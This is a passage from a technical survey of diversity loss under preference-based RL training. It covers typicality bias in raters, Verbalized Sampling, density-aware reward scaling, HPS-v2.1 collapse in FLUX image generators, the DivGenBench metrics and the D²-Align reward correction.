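MARA and inverse probability scaling both require the probability of an answer. MARA uses the language model's probability for the exact string, which is easy to compute by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. But "Call her Pewter" and "How about Pewter?" are different strings that suggest the same name. MARA's target gives equal weight to every good string, which can create a new imbalance in favour of ideas that can be worded in more ways. If Pewter had a thousand acceptable phrasings and Smokey a hundred,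 Pewter would end up ten times as likely.

Inverse probability scaling counts outcomes instead of strings, so it needs a rule for deciding when two outputs have the same outcome. Such a rule exists for puzzle solutions and molecules, but usually not for free text and images, where no two outputs in a group will be identical. Every output then has a frequency of 1/G, where G is the group size, and scaling multiplies all the rewards by the same factor. GRPO's normalisation cancels that factor, so the correction has no effect.

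Shekhawat, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Density-Aware Reward Scaling*, replace the count with a measure of crowding. If yᵢ is the embedding of output i, the density around it is the sum, over all outputs j in the group, of

exp(−‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖² / 2h²).

An identical output adds 1 to this sum and a distant one adds almost nothing, so the density is a soft count of similar outputs. The method divides each reward by this density and continues with GRPO as usual. The encoder and the width h determine which outputs count as similar. If h is tiny, every output has a density of about 1 and the rewards don't change. If h is huge, every output has a density of about G, so all the rewards shrink by about the same factor and the effect cancels. The method works only when h is between these extremes.

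Shekhawat and colleagues tested this on a navigation problem with four equally good destinations, where the correct share for each is 25%. The GRPO policy went to one destination every time. With density scaling, the shares were 25.4%, 25.2%, 25.8% and 23.6%. A GFlowNet, a type of model designed to sample in proportion to reward, had less even shares, from 19% to 32%, but reproduced the fine detail around each destination slightly better. GRPO had the highest average reward, 6.96 against 4.59 for density scaling, because it stayed close to the peak of its one destination.

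They then trained a language model to rewrite prompts for an image generator with fixed weights. The system makes one image from each rewritten prompt, scores it and divides the score by the density of similar images in the group. Density scaling increased the diversity of both prompts and images across several data sets, language models and reward settings, and the images still matched the original request well. Unlike the navigation test, this experiment cannot show that the policy samples in proportion to reward, because nobody knows the correct distribution of images for a prompt.

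## Human raters who favour familiar text

In the cat example, the reward was accurate, and the 6 to 1 odds between Smokey and Pewter came from the reference model. But labellers might pick Smokey slightly more often than Pewter only because they have heard the name more often. A reward model that learned their choices accurately would score Smokey higher, and training would widen the reference model's existing imbalance. Zhang and colleagues call this preference for familiar text typicality bias. They draw on earlier psychology research, which found that people come to like what they see repeatedly and judge text that is easy to process to be truer and better.

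### A reward for being likely

Zhang and colleagues write the learned reward as a sum of two parts:

r(y) = r_true(y) + α log π₀(y).

The first part is how useful the answer is for the task. The second part uses log-probability under the reference model as a measure of familiarity, since a model trained to predict a vast amount of text gives typical text a high probability. The weight α sets the strength of the bias. (They also include a noise term that depends only on the prompt and so cancels out.)

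Putting this reward into the formula for the target distribution multiplies π₀(y) by exp((α/β) log π₀(y)), which is π₀(y) to the power α/β. The result is

target(y) = π₀(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(r_true(y)/β) / Z.

If α equals β, the exponent is 2, and odds of 6 to 1 between equally useful answers become 36 to 1. With both at 0.1, Smokey gets 89%, Pewter 2.5% and Shadow 8%, compared with 74%, 12% and 14% when the reward was accurate. Lowering β now also widens the odds between equally useful answers, which it did not do with the accurate reward. If β drops to 0.05 while α stays at 0.1, the exponent is 3 and the odds are 216 to 1.

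The derivation uses π₀ both for the pretrained base model, which defines familiarity, and for the reference model in the KL penalty. In practice the two often differ, because the reference model has usually already learned from demonstrations. In that case only the base model's odds are raised to the power α/β. If the base model favoured Smokey by 2 to 1 and the reference model by 6 to 1, the target odds at α = β would be 2 × 6, or 12 to 1.

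It is debatable whether this is reward bias, because the reward model matches what the labellers chose. But comparing two answers at a time doesn't show how much variety people want. A labeller who prefers the mugged-coffee joke to the latte joke may not want to hear it five times in a row.

### The evidence for the bias

In the HelpSteer dataset, people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers in which both answers had the same prompt and the same correctness rating. They measured typicality as an answer's average log-probability per token under two large base models, Llama 3.1 405B and GLM 4.5. They fitted a Bradley-Terry model that uses only the difference in typicality to predict which answer got the higher helpfulness rating.

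The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama and 0.65 with GLM, each with a standard error of 0.07. An answer one standard deviation more typical than the other in its pair wins about 59% of the time. On all 28,283 pairs, with correctness as a second predictor, the estimates were 0.46 and 0.49.

They also took 2,500 pairs from each of four other preference datasets and counted how often the preferred answer was the more likely one under five other base models. The rates ranged from 52% to 62%. The lowest, on a set of summaries, is within sampling error of 50%. They did not match the answers for correctness here, so better answers may simply have been more likely. GPT-4, not people, labelled one of the datasets, UltraFeedback, and the rates there were still 57.5% to 60.2%.

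The HelpSteer result is good evidence that raters favour likelier text, but not that they favour it because it is familiar. A clear, well-organised answer is likelier under a base model than a muddled one, and raters are right to find it more helpful even when both are equally correct. The regression cannot separate clarity from familiarity. It also does not control for length. Later tokens in a text are usually easier to predict, so longer answers tend to have a higher per-token average, and raters often favour longer answers too. A better test would use pairs that are equally clear and long but differ in how common their ideas are.

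The estimate also has to be converted before it can be used in the formula for the target, because it applies to the average log-probability per token and the formula uses the total for the whole answer. For two answers of 200 tokens each, 0.57 per unit of the average is about 0.003 per unit of the total. At β = 0.05, this gives an exponent of 1.06, which raises odds of 6 to 1 to 6.6 to 1. At β = 0.001, the same odds rise to about 1,000 to 1. For answers of 10 tokens at β = 0.05, they rise to 46 to 1, if the HelpSteer estimate holds for such short texts. The bias could therefore matter a great deal for short outputs such as jokes and names, or under a weak KL penalty, and very little for long answers under a moderate penalty.

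Raters may not be the only source of such a bias, because a reward model usually starts as a language model. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied the highest-scoring answers to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A reward model built on Google's Gemma gave its top scores to variants of "Love", and one built on Meta's Llama to variants of "Freedom", although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data. The probabilities that the underlying language models gave to such words differed in the same direction. This finding concerns particular values, not typicality in general, but it shows that a reward model can inherit a preference for likely words from its starting weights.

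Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, looked for the bias in chat models that act as judges. They asked models from each stage of training in two 7-billion-parameter families, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, which of two short stories was better. Training on preferences did not noticeably change which stories the judges favoured. No trained judge's preference for the more predictable story grew by as much as one percentage point over its base model's, and the data make a rise of more than about three points on an average pair unlikely. This is only weak evidence against the theory, because the judges were chat models answering a question, not reward models fitted to labels.

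### Verbalized Sampling

Zhang and colleagues' remedy changes the prompt and leaves the trained model as it is. For example, "Tell me a joke about coffee" becomes a request for five jokes about coffee with a probability for each. In a variant, the user asks only for responses with a probability below a threshold, such as 0.10. In tests with Gemini 2.5 Flash, lower thresholds gave more varied output.

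They argue that a policy collapses separately on each prompt. If it always returns the most likely completion, a request for one joke always gets the same joke, and a request for a list of jokes always gets the same list, which still contains several jokes. If the prompt also asks for probabilities, the list comes with weights that could match the base model's distribution. The proof shows that such an output is possible, but not that a trained policy will produce it.

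Some evidence suggests that the stated probabilities are informative. Direct requests to name a US state returned California 95% of the time, but the probabilities that Claude 4 Sonnet stated for the states, averaged over ten trials, were close to the states' frequencies in a large pretraining corpus, with a KL divergence of 0.12. *CogGym* (2026), which compares models and people on cognitive experiments, reports a similar result for Gemini 3.1 Pro. On text experiments, the median divergence from the distribution of human answers was 0.11 for the model's stated distributions and 0.29 for ten repeated samples. However, the model was asked to predict how people vary only when it stated a distribution.

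For creative writing, Zhang and colleagues generated 30 outputs per prompt with each method and measured embedding diversity as a percentage, averaged over several models.

| Task | One answer per request | Plain list of five | Verbalized Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Jokes | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |

Verbalized Sampling, which asks a model for a list of responses with their probabilities, roughly doubles the diversity of poems and jokes, but most of the gain comes from asking for a list. For jokes, the list accounts for 29 of the 32.5 points gained. Human ratings of diversity, on a scale from 1 to 4, show the same pattern for jokes (1.83 without a list, 2.93 with a list, and 3.01 with a list and probabilities). In the ratings for poems and stories, the probabilities mattered more than the list.

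The basic version lowered quality by 4.3 points in smaller models and 2.7 in larger ones; poems typically scored in the 60s. Versions that have the model reason step by step first, or that spread the request over several turns, largely avoided this loss and improved quality in larger models.

An independent comparison, *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026), is less favourable to Verbalized Sampling. On a set of simple questions, GPT-4o reached 93% coverage when the prompt asked for a plain list of up to 100 answers, and 78% with the original Verbalized Sampling prompt. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model reached 92% with the list prompt and 89% with Verbalized Sampling.

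Verbalized Sampling works around the bias without changing the reward model or the policy's weights. A user who asks for one joke will still get the one about the mugged coffee, and a new policy trained on the same reward will have the same problem. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) provides evidence that the prompt removes only some of the collapse. Its method resets some layers of a post-trained model to their pretrained values, which further increased diversity even when every model in the comparison received the Verbalized Sampling prompt.

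Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) point out in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* that the method also has no memory of earlier requests. Language models reuse a few names, such as Elara and Elias, across thousands of stories. The researchers had 20 models write stories with blanks for the names and then propose several sets of names with probabilities. This alone cut the rate at which two characters shared a name by 89% on average. Adding a running count of names already used brought the reduction to 95%, so memory added little here.

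### Subtracting the bias from the reward

With a reliable estimate of α, the bias could be corrected simply by training on r(y) − α log π₀(y). This removes the extra power of π₀ from the target and returns the odds of Smokey to Pewter to 6 to 1. The two names do not become equally likely, because the subtraction removes only the raters' added preference for familiar text. MARA's bonus would make them equally likely, provided both names pass its threshold.

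Finding α is difficult because the estimate must be in the same units as the reward model's scores, hold for the prompts used in training, and measure only familiarity. An estimate that partly measures clarity would penalise clear writing.

The relationship must also hold for very unlikely text. If α is 0.1 and a garbled answer has a total log-probability 50 below that of a normal one, the subtraction gives the garbled answer 5 extra points of reward. This cancels the bias if the reward model took off 5 points for unfamiliarity, but rewards gibberish if the model's scores level off for very unlikely text. Nik Khah and Bahreini cite earlier work in which the quality of generated text fell at both ends of the likelihood range, which is another reason to doubt that one α fits everywhere.

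*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) describes an equivalent correction that changes the KL penalty instead. The penalty has one term that rewards entropy and another that penalises outputs with low probability under the reference model, and the method weights them separately. If the entropy weight stays at β and the other falls to β − α, the target is the same as after subtracting the typicality term. When α = β, the second weight is zero, because the raters' preference for likely text already keeps the policy near the reference model. In the paper's experiments, a setting between the usual penalty and one that reproduces the population's preferences worked best.

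The closest test of the subtraction itself, on mathematics and puzzles, is *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (Gai, Zeng and colleagues, 2025). The method subtracts a multiple of the log-probability from the training signal for correct answers and adds a multiple of it for incorrect ones. In practice, it uses the current policy's log-probability, which made training more stable than using the base model's.

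They compared this with an entropy bonus, which encourages unlikely answers whether right or wrong. The bonus raised the chance of at least one correct answer in eight attempts by 3.4% on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle with about 16 solutions per problem, but lowered it by 6% on mathematics problems with about four solutions each. The selective version improved on ordinary GRPO in both settings. On mathematics, the gains were 0.2 to 2.9 percentage points for a single attempt and 0.5 to 6.7 for 64 attempts.

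This supports limiting any correction to good answers. It does not test Zhang and colleagues' assumption about the bias, because the reward came from an automatic checker that did not score familiar text higher. With a learned reward model, the same biased scores would determine which answers are good enough to receive the correction.

### Which training stage loses the variety

If the raters' preference is the main cause of collapse, diversity should fall mostly when a policy learns from comparisons. Language models usually learn to imitate example answers through supervised fine-tuning (SFT) before they go through RLHF or direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO fits the policy to recorded comparisons without a separate reward model, but it has the same target distribution as RLHF.

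Zhang and colleagues found that diversity fell more before training on comparisons began than during it. They measured poems from Tulu 3, a 70-billion-parameter family with public checkpoints. Diversity was 45.4% in the base model, 20.8% after SFT and 10.8% after DPO. With Verbalized Sampling, it stayed near 30% at each stage after SFT. The drop during DPO is consistent with typicality bias, but raters' choices between answers cannot explain the earlier drop.

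The answer also varies with the training data. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* follows two versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning with automatic checks. The Think version was trained on reasoning from two teacher models. The Instruct version started from Think's SFT checkpoint and was then trained on data from a wider range of sources. The table shows the changes in embedding diversity as percentages of the base model's, averaged over 15 tasks.

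| Version | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |

DPO removed over a third of the diversity remaining in Instruct but little from Think, which had little left. GPT models judged some of the preference pairs for Instruct, so any preference for familiar text in those pairs did not come directly from human raters. Models trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model, without SFT or DPO, kept 93% of its diversity but were much less accurate.

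Part of the drop in variety came from losing incorrect answers. Correct answers becoming less varied accounted for 57% to 64% of the drop on mathematics, but less than 10% on HumanEval, a programming test.

The paper concludes that changes at inference time alone cannot solve the problem, but the only change it tested was switching off the model's reasoning, which restored almost no diversity. Verbalized Sampling, a different inference-time change, recovered some diversity in the Tulu results.

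Typicality bias also predicts that training on comparisons will make text more likely under a base model. Nik Khah and Bahreini tested this by scoring each family's stories with the other family's base model, which had not written them. Zephyr's stories were 24.9% less surprising per token after SFT and still 24.0% less surprising after DPO. The figures for OLMo-2 were 9.2% and 7.0%. By this measure, DPO added nothing to the change from SFT. The stories did become more predictable under each family's own final model after DPO, so preference training may have strengthened each family's own style more than it favoured text that is typical in general.

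### Error in fitting the model

Another possible cause is that a model has not learned its target accurately. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* measures diversity by the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt match. Suppose half of a population answers "yes" to a survey question. One model, fitted to a small sample, says "yes" 70% of the time, and another, fitted to a different sample, says it 30% of the time. The models are right on average, but two answers from either one match 58% of the time, compared with 50% for two people. Random error in fitting therefore raises the match rate, just as mode collapse does.

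For single-token outputs, the paper splits the expected difference in matching probability into three terms:

variance between fits + squared average error + 2 × (sum of target probability × average error).

The first two are never negative, so they push towards collapse. The third can have either sign. It is negative when the model gives too little probability to common answers, and it can then make the model too diverse overall. The paper proves that the gap in matching probability is at most the square root of KL(target ‖ model), so the gap shrinks to zero as the model approaches its target.

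To test this, the paper fine-tunes four small language models on human answers to three large opinion surveys. Before fine-tuning, two answers from the same model matched 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as answers from two people for three of the models. The fourth model started close to the human rate, became much more repetitive when fine-tuned on small amounts of data, reaching 2.2 times the human rate on one survey, and then recovered. Beyond about 3,000 examples, the median ratio of the model's match rate to the human rate was within 10% of 1 for every model and survey. On programming problems, two of the models began too diverse and two too repetitive, and all four moved towards the human level.

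These models learned from the answers of the population they were meant to imitate. Learning from comparisons is different because more choices by the same raters would make the estimate of their bias more precise but would not reduce the bias. The paper allows for this by splitting a preference-trained policy's excess repetition into the policy's distance from its target distribution and that target's distance from the distribution people want. Better fitting can remove only the first distance. Similarly, a perfect fit in SFT on two teachers would reproduce the teachers' narrow range.

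These causes can therefore combine, but the share of a policy's collapse due to each depends on which others have already been counted. Suppose a user wants to see Smokey and Pewter equally often, so that two draws should match 50% of the time. At the reference model's odds of 6 to 1, they match 76% of the time, and with typicality bias at α = β, they match 95% of the time. If a training failure then makes the policy produce only Smokey, they always match. Counted in this order, the reference model adds 26 percentage points, the raters 19 and the training failure 5. Without the raters' bias, the same training failure would add 24 points, and the policy would still produce only Smokey.

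## Image generators trained on the HPS-v2.1 reward model

Bias in the reward is often visible in an image generator's output. Chen and colleagues trained FLUX.1-dev, a flow-matching image generator released in 2024, on HPS-v2.1. The score rose, but the pictures began to look alike. The model produced near-identical faces when prompted for people of different ages and ethnicities, and when prompted for dark or black-and-white pictures, it produced the same look as in its other pictures. They call this preference mode collapse, in which training on human preferences makes the policy converge on a narrow set of high-scoring outputs.

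### What HPS-v2.1 rewards

HPS-v2.1 gives high scores to smooth, glossy, over-rendered pictures. *DanceGRPO* (Xue, Wu and colleagues, 2025), which adapts GRPO to image and video generators, found that policies trained on HPS-v2.1 alone tend to produce unnatural, "oily" pictures. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained a different generator on an HPS model and got oversaturated colours. *Follow-Your-Preference* (2025), which studies filling in missing parts of pictures, also reports bright lighting and busy, detailed compositions. The detailed compositions fit poorly with *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2025), which describes a preference for smooth pictures with little detail, although a crowded scene can still have waxy surfaces.

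Chen and colleagues illustrate the bias with a prompt for a minimalist picture. The resulting picture is oily and over-rendered, and a person scores it low, but HPS-v2.1 scores it high. Appending "realistic" to the prompt lowers the HPS-v2.1 score because it moves the prompt's embedding away from the picture's.

The drop shows that HPS-v2.1 can distinguish glossy pictures from realistic ones when the prompt mentions realism. It doesn't prove that the original score was too high, because a similarity score should fall when the prompt asks for something the picture lacks. Shen and colleagues used this distinction to measure realism. They scored pictures with "Realistic photo" in front of the prompt and again with "CG Render", and took the difference. After training with DanceGRPO, FLUX's ordinary HPS score rose from 0.289 to 0.297, but its realism measure fell from 0.463 to 0.414.

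*Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) found that HPS-v2.1 is also biased toward attractive faces, giving them higher scores whatever the caption. Individual raters have the same preference, so the reward model may be reproducing their choices correctly, as with familiar text.

### DivGenBench

Chen and colleagues built DivGenBench to measure the loss of variety. It has 3,200 prompts, 800 each for identity, style, layout and tone. Identity prompts ask for a portrait and specify age, ethnicity, gender and features such as arched eyebrows. Style prompts combine a scene with one of 27 art styles. Layout prompts ask for two to five of some everyday object, and tone prompts add one of 18 phrases about brightness, contrast or saturation, such as "dimly lit".

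The Identity Divergence Score (IDS) is the average similarity between generated faces, so despite its name a lower score means more variety. A face-recognition network turns each of the N faces into a vector v, and

IDS = 2 / (N(N − 1)) × sum over pairs i < j of (vᵢ · vⱼ) / (‖vᵢ‖ ‖vⱼ‖).

Artistic Style Coverage (ASC) estimates how much of the stylistic range of real paintings a policy reaches. For each generated picture, the method finds the painting closest in style in a large collection, and counts how many different paintings come up. From that count it estimates s\*, the number that would come up with unlimited samples. Suppose 800 pictures match 400 different paintings. If every reachable painting is equally likely to come up, s\* is about 500, because further samples would still find new ones. If the pictures match only 100 paintings, s\* is about 100. A separate set of real paintings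 goes through the same steps, and

ASC = s\*(generated pictures) / s\*(real paintings).

The Spatial Dispersion Index (SDI) measures how differently a policy arranges the same objects. A detector draws a box around each object, and an algorithm matches the boxes in picture A with those in picture B so that they overlap as much as possible. The overlap of two boxes, IoU, is the area they share divided by the area they cover together. Then

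similarity(A, B) = (sum of IoU over matched boxes) / max(boxes in A, boxes in B),

SDI = 1 − average similarity,

where the average covers all pairs of pictures for a prompt, and then all prompts. If two pictures each show two tennis rackets, one in the same place and one somewhere else entirely, their similarity is 0.5. Inconsistent counting also raises SDI: a picture of three sandwiches and a picture of five can't have a similarity above 0.6.

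The Photographic Variance Score (PVS) starts from each picture's mean saturation s, mean brightness v and contrast c, and adds up their standard deviations across pictures:

PVS = sd(s) + sd(v) + sd(c).

Only SDI compares several pictures generated from the same prompt. The other three metrics pool pictures from different prompts, so DivGenBench mostly measures across-prompt diversity, meaning whether users get variety when they ask for it. These three metrics also don't measure whether the variety matches the request. If a policy made every "low key" picture bright and every "high key" picture dark, its PVS would not fall.

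### The collapse

Chen and colleagues trained FLUX for 300 steps with DanceGRPO and, separately, with Flow-GRPO, then repeated both runs with the CLIP score as a second reward. The table gives HPS as a cosine similarity, not multiplied by 100. GenEval tests whether pictures contain the right objects in the right numbers, colours and positions.

| Policy | HPS | IDS (lower is more varied) | ASC | SDI | PVS | GenEval |
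|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX | 0.310 | 0.280 | 0.179 | 0.563 | 0.408 | 0.663 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.361 | 0.348 | 0.130 | 0.488 | 0.259 | 0.522 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.367 | 0.391 | 0.044 | 0.389 | 0.168 | 0.517 |
| DanceGRPO with CLIP | 0.333 | 0.252 | 0.108 | 0.523 | 0.344 | 0.581 |
| Flow-GRPO with CLIP | 0.343 | 0.276 | 0.133 | 0.506 | 0.316 | 0.636 |

Flow-GRPO reached the highest HPS score and lost the most variety. Its style coverage fell by three quarters and its tonal spread by 59%. DanceGRPO scored almost as high on HPS but lost only 27% of its style coverage and 37% of its tonal spread, so the optimiser matters as well as the reward. GenEval scores fell by about 0.14 under both. Checking the results with a second preference model might not have revealed the problem, because Flow-GRPO also raised the score from ImageReward, another preference model, from 1.670 to 1.703.

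The results have no error bars, and the baselines may not be optimally tuned. Chen and colleagues took Flow-GRPO's settings from a configuration for PickScore, and a KL penalty tuned for HPS-v2.1 might have preserved more variety. DanceGRPO has no KL penalty by default because Xue and colleagues saw little difference in performance without one. But their image benchmarks do not measure diversity, so they could have missed the penalty's main benefit.

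### Adding a second reward

Because reward models use different scales, DanceGRPO combines advantages instead of raw scores:

advantage = (HPS − group mean) / group sd + (CLIP − group mean) / group sd.

A glossy picture that is 1.5 standard deviations above its group's mean on HPS and 1 below it on CLIP gets an advantage of 0.5. A more natural picture that is 0.5 standard deviations above the mean on both gets 1.0, so training reinforces it more.

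In Chen and colleagues' tests, the second reward partly reduced mode collapse. Flow-GRPO improved on all four diversity metrics, but only its IDS returned to FLUX's level. DanceGRPO's faces became more varied than FLUX's, but its style coverage fell further, from 0.130 to 0.108. Both policies ended with lower HPS scores, so they may have kept more variety partly because they optimised HPS less.

These runs are a poor test of combining rewards and may understate what a second reward can do, because adding CLIP as a reward did not raise the CLIP score. Chen and colleagues' policy trained with both rewards ended with a CLIP score of 0.286, below FLUX's 0.315 and the 0.293 of the policy trained on HPS alone. When Xue and colleagues added CLIP to their own DanceGRPO training, FLUX's CLIP score rose from 0.405 to 0.427 and its GenEval score from 0.659 to 0.687.

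Shen and colleagues give a reason to expect even a well-tuned combination to help only partly: CLIP's bias towards underexposed pictures offsets the oversaturation that HPS-v2.1 rewards, but both biases remain. Hong and colleagues saw a similar result when they combined an HPS model with an object detector. Training was more stable, but the pictures were still oversaturated.

### What raters thought

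Chen and colleagues showed 20 people images from FLUX, DanceGRPO, Flow-GRPO and two other methods, for 80 sets of prompts, and asked which model best delivered the requested variety. The automatic metrics don't account for what was requested. For tone, participants chose FLUX 26.7% of the time, DanceGRPO 10.3% and Flow-GRPO 7.7%. For style, they chose FLUX 18.2% of the time and Flow-GRPO 8.6%.

In Shen and colleagues' study, trained annotators rated single pictures for 500 prompts. The share rated excellent for realism fell from 8.2% for FLUX to 5.3% after DanceGRPO training on HPS-v2.1, and the share rated excellent overall fell from 5.3% to 3.7%. Training had raised the HPS score by only 0.008, so the pictures got worse well before the score reached the levels in Chen and colleagues' table.

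Xue and colleagues report the opposite. In their own test on 240 prompts, artists consistently preferred the trained FLUX model. The results may disagree because Xue and colleagues usually add the CLIP reward to HPS-v2.1.

### Reward bias or strong optimisation?

Chen and colleagues blame reward bias, but other researchers argue that strong optimisation would cause collapse with any reward. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (2026) attributes collapse to a KL penalty that is too weak and a feedback loop in which the policy reinforces what it already samples most, both of which can occur even when the reward is accurate. *When Policy Entropy Constraint Fails* (2026) adds that policy entropy can't be used to detect collapse in a flow model, because the noise schedule keeps it constant while the images become more alike. *GRPO-Guard* (2025) attributes over-optimisation to how these algorithms limit the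 size of their updates.

DivGenBench can help separate this explanation from reward bias. Strong optimisation of an accurate reward would push the policy towards the best picture for each prompt. The best charcoal sketch differs from the best Polaroid, so the policy could lose all variety within each prompt and still produce many styles across prompts. The fall in SDI therefore fits both explanations, but the falls in ASC and PVS suggest that the reward gives too little weight to the requested style or tone.

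*Position* (2025) observed this fault directly in HPSv3, the successor to HPS-v2.1. HPSv3 scored clean pictures above professional photographs with a deliberately unattractive look, even when the prompt asked for that look. The argument from ASC and PVS is weakened, though, by the fact that one network handles all prompts. A crude update could spread a look that scores best on common prompts to prompts where other looks score better.

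The reward evidently determines which look a policy converges on, so strong optimisation alone doesn't predict it. Hong and colleagues trained the same generator with different rewards. An HPS model led to saturated colours, and an object detector led to simple scenes centred on the requested objects. The detector also reduced diversity, so a policy can lose variety even when its reward doesn't favour glossy images.

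*Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) found convergence without training a policy, by using reward models to optimise individual pictures. With an HPS model or ImageReward, more than 80% of pictures of Black subjects ended up classified as White. Feedback from repeated sampling cannot explain this, because there was no policy to sample high-reward pictures more often.

In *RewardDance*, Wu, Gao and colleagues (2025) varied the size of the reward model. During training, the spread of reward scores shrank from 0.021 to 0.006 with a 2-billion-parameter reward model, but only from 0.058 to 0.054 with a 26-billion-parameter one. They treat a small spread as a sign of mode collapse, but it is weak evidence because very different pictures can get similar scores.

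The strongest support for the view that optimisation causes mode collapse comes from Liu and colleagues, who trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on PickScore. Without a KL penalty, the score rose from 21.72 to 23.41, and different random seeds gave nearly identical pictures. With the penalty, the score reached 23.31 and the pictures stayed varied. The policy therefore achieved 94% of the gain without collapsing, even though the reward model and its biases were the same. Liu and colleagues showed the difference in sample pictures but did not measure diversity.

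Chen and colleagues tested reward bias most directly by repeating the DanceGRPO run with a learned correction to the reward model's text embedding and leaving the other settings alone. IDS improved from 0.348 to 0.278 and PVS from 0.259 to 0.437. Both scores were about as good as FLUX's or better. However, HPS reached only 0.319, compared with 0.361 without the correction, so the corrected policy may have kept its variety partly because it had moved less far from FLUX. A decisive test would compare the two policies at the same distance from FLUX.

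## D²-Align: a learned correction to the reward model's text embedding

Chen and colleagues' method, Directional Decoupling Alignment (D²-Align), adds a correction to DanceGRPO. The correction is a single vector, b, which shifts the prompt's embedding before HPS-v2.1 compares it with a picture. D²-Align learns b while the generator is frozen, then trains the generator on the corrected score. The weights of HPS-v2.1 never change.

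### From control words to a vector

HPS-v2.1 scores a picture against a text, so a developer can change what gets rewarded by changing the text. Shen and colleagues do this in Semantic Relative Preference Optimization (SRPO). Like their realism measure, SRPO scores a picture once with a desired attribute in the prompt, such as "realistic", and once with an unwanted one. The reward is the first score minus the second, so anything that raises both equally has no effect. Suppose a natural-looking picture scores 0.33 with the desired wording and 0.30 with the unwanted wording, while a glossy one scores 0.37 and 0.36. The glossy picture scores higher under both wordings, but the natural-looking one gets the larger reward, 0.03 compared with 0.01.

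If v is the picture's embedding and C₁ and C₂ are the embeddings of the two worded prompts, the difference is v · (C₁ − C₂). Shen and colleagues also give a version that keeps more of the prompt:

reward = v · (kC₁ + (1 − k)C₂).

When k is above 1, the text embedding moves past C₁, away from C₂. The formula is modeled on classifier-free guidance, a standard way to make image generators follow their prompts more closely.

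How well this works depends on the words. "Painting", the most frequent word in the HPS training data, gave the best results. "Cyberpunk" is rarer there, and training with it produced grid-like artefacts. Shen and colleagues suggest learnable tokens as a possible improvement. Chen and colleagues do something similar by replacing the words with a vector learned by gradient descent.

### The two stages

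Let e be the prompt's embedding, scaled to length 1. D²-Align shifts it by b in both directions and rescales the results:

e₊ = (e + b) / ‖e + b‖,

e₋ = (e − b) / ‖e − b‖.

It then moves from e₋ through e₊ and beyond:

ẽ = e₋ + ω(e₊ − e₋), with ω = 1.5.

This is the SRPO formula with e₊ and e₋ in place of the two worded prompts. The corrected reward is the cosine similarity between v and ẽ.

Stage 1 learns b over 3,000 steps. At each step, the frozen FLUX model generates a picture for a prompt, and the program adjusts b to raise that picture's corrected reward. Stage 2 freezes b and trains FLUX for 20 steps to raise the same corrected reward.

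Stage 2 does not use GRPO. It passes the gradient of the reward straight back through the reward model into the generator, which requires a clean picture that depends on the generator's current weights. Denoising from scratch would provide one, but the gradient would have to pass through dozens of steps. D²-Align instead takes a finished picture, adds a known noise ε, and has the generator perform a single denoising step. Because the program knows ε, it can remove the remaining noise exactly:

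x̂₀ = (xₜ₋₁ − σₜ₋₁ε) / αₜ₋₁,

where xₜ₋₁ is the picture after that step, and αₜ₋₁ and σₜ₋₁ are the weights of picture and noise in it. Only one step relies on the network's prediction, so x̂₀ is close to the finished picture even when the program adds a lot of noise. SRPO uses the same technique. Shen and colleagues saw FLUX's pictures change noticeably within 30 steps of such training, while GRPO needed more than 100.

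### What the correction adds to the score

Collecting the terms in e and b gives

ẽ = (ω/‖e + b‖ − (ω − 1)/‖e − b‖) e + (ω/‖e + b‖ + (ω − 1)/‖e − b‖) b.

The corrected embedding is therefore always a multiple of e plus a multiple of b. If b is at right angles to e, both lengths equal √(1 + ‖b‖²), and the formula shrinks to

ẽ = (e + (2ω − 1)b) / √(1 + ‖b‖²).

At ω = 1.5 this points in the same direction as e + 2b. Cosine similarity ignores length, so for a picture embedding v of length 1,

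corrected reward = (v · e + 2 v · b) / √(1 + 4‖b‖²).

The term v · e is the ordinary HPS score. The term v · b measures how far the picture's embedding points along a direction that is the same for every prompt. The denominator is the same for every picture.

Suppose a glossy picture has an HPS score of 0.36 and a natural one has 0.33. Let b have length 0.5, and let v · b be 0.10 for the glossy picture and 0.13 for the natural one. The corrected reward is 0.40 for the glossy picture and 0.42 for the natural one, so the natural picture now ranks higher.

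The formula also shows that changing ω has the same effect as changing the length of b. For example, doubling b and setting ω to 1 gives e + 2b again. So when Chen and colleagues varied ω with b already learned, they were in effect varying the strength of the correction.

Nothing in the training keeps b at right angles to the prompt embeddings, so prompts that already lean towards b get a stronger correction. For example, if b has length 0.5, the corrected embedding points along e + 3.1b when the angle between b and e is 60°, and along e + 1.6b when it is 120°.

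Apart from that variation, the method assumes that the reward bias is a linear function of the picture's embedding and is about the same for every prompt. This is a little weaker than assuming a single bias. If the reward model overrates both glossy surfaces and attractive faces, and each adds a linear term to the score, one vector can offset their sum.

A bias that depends on the prompt is harder to correct. The reward model probably scores a glossy finish too highly when the prompt asks for a charcoal sketch, but a high score may be right when the prompt asks for a computer-generated sports car. If b is orthogonal to both prompts' embeddings, the correction changes the two scores in the same way. It also can't make the reward model more sensitive to a requested style or tone. The loss of variety across prompts suggests that low sensitivity to these is part of the problem with HPS-v2.1.

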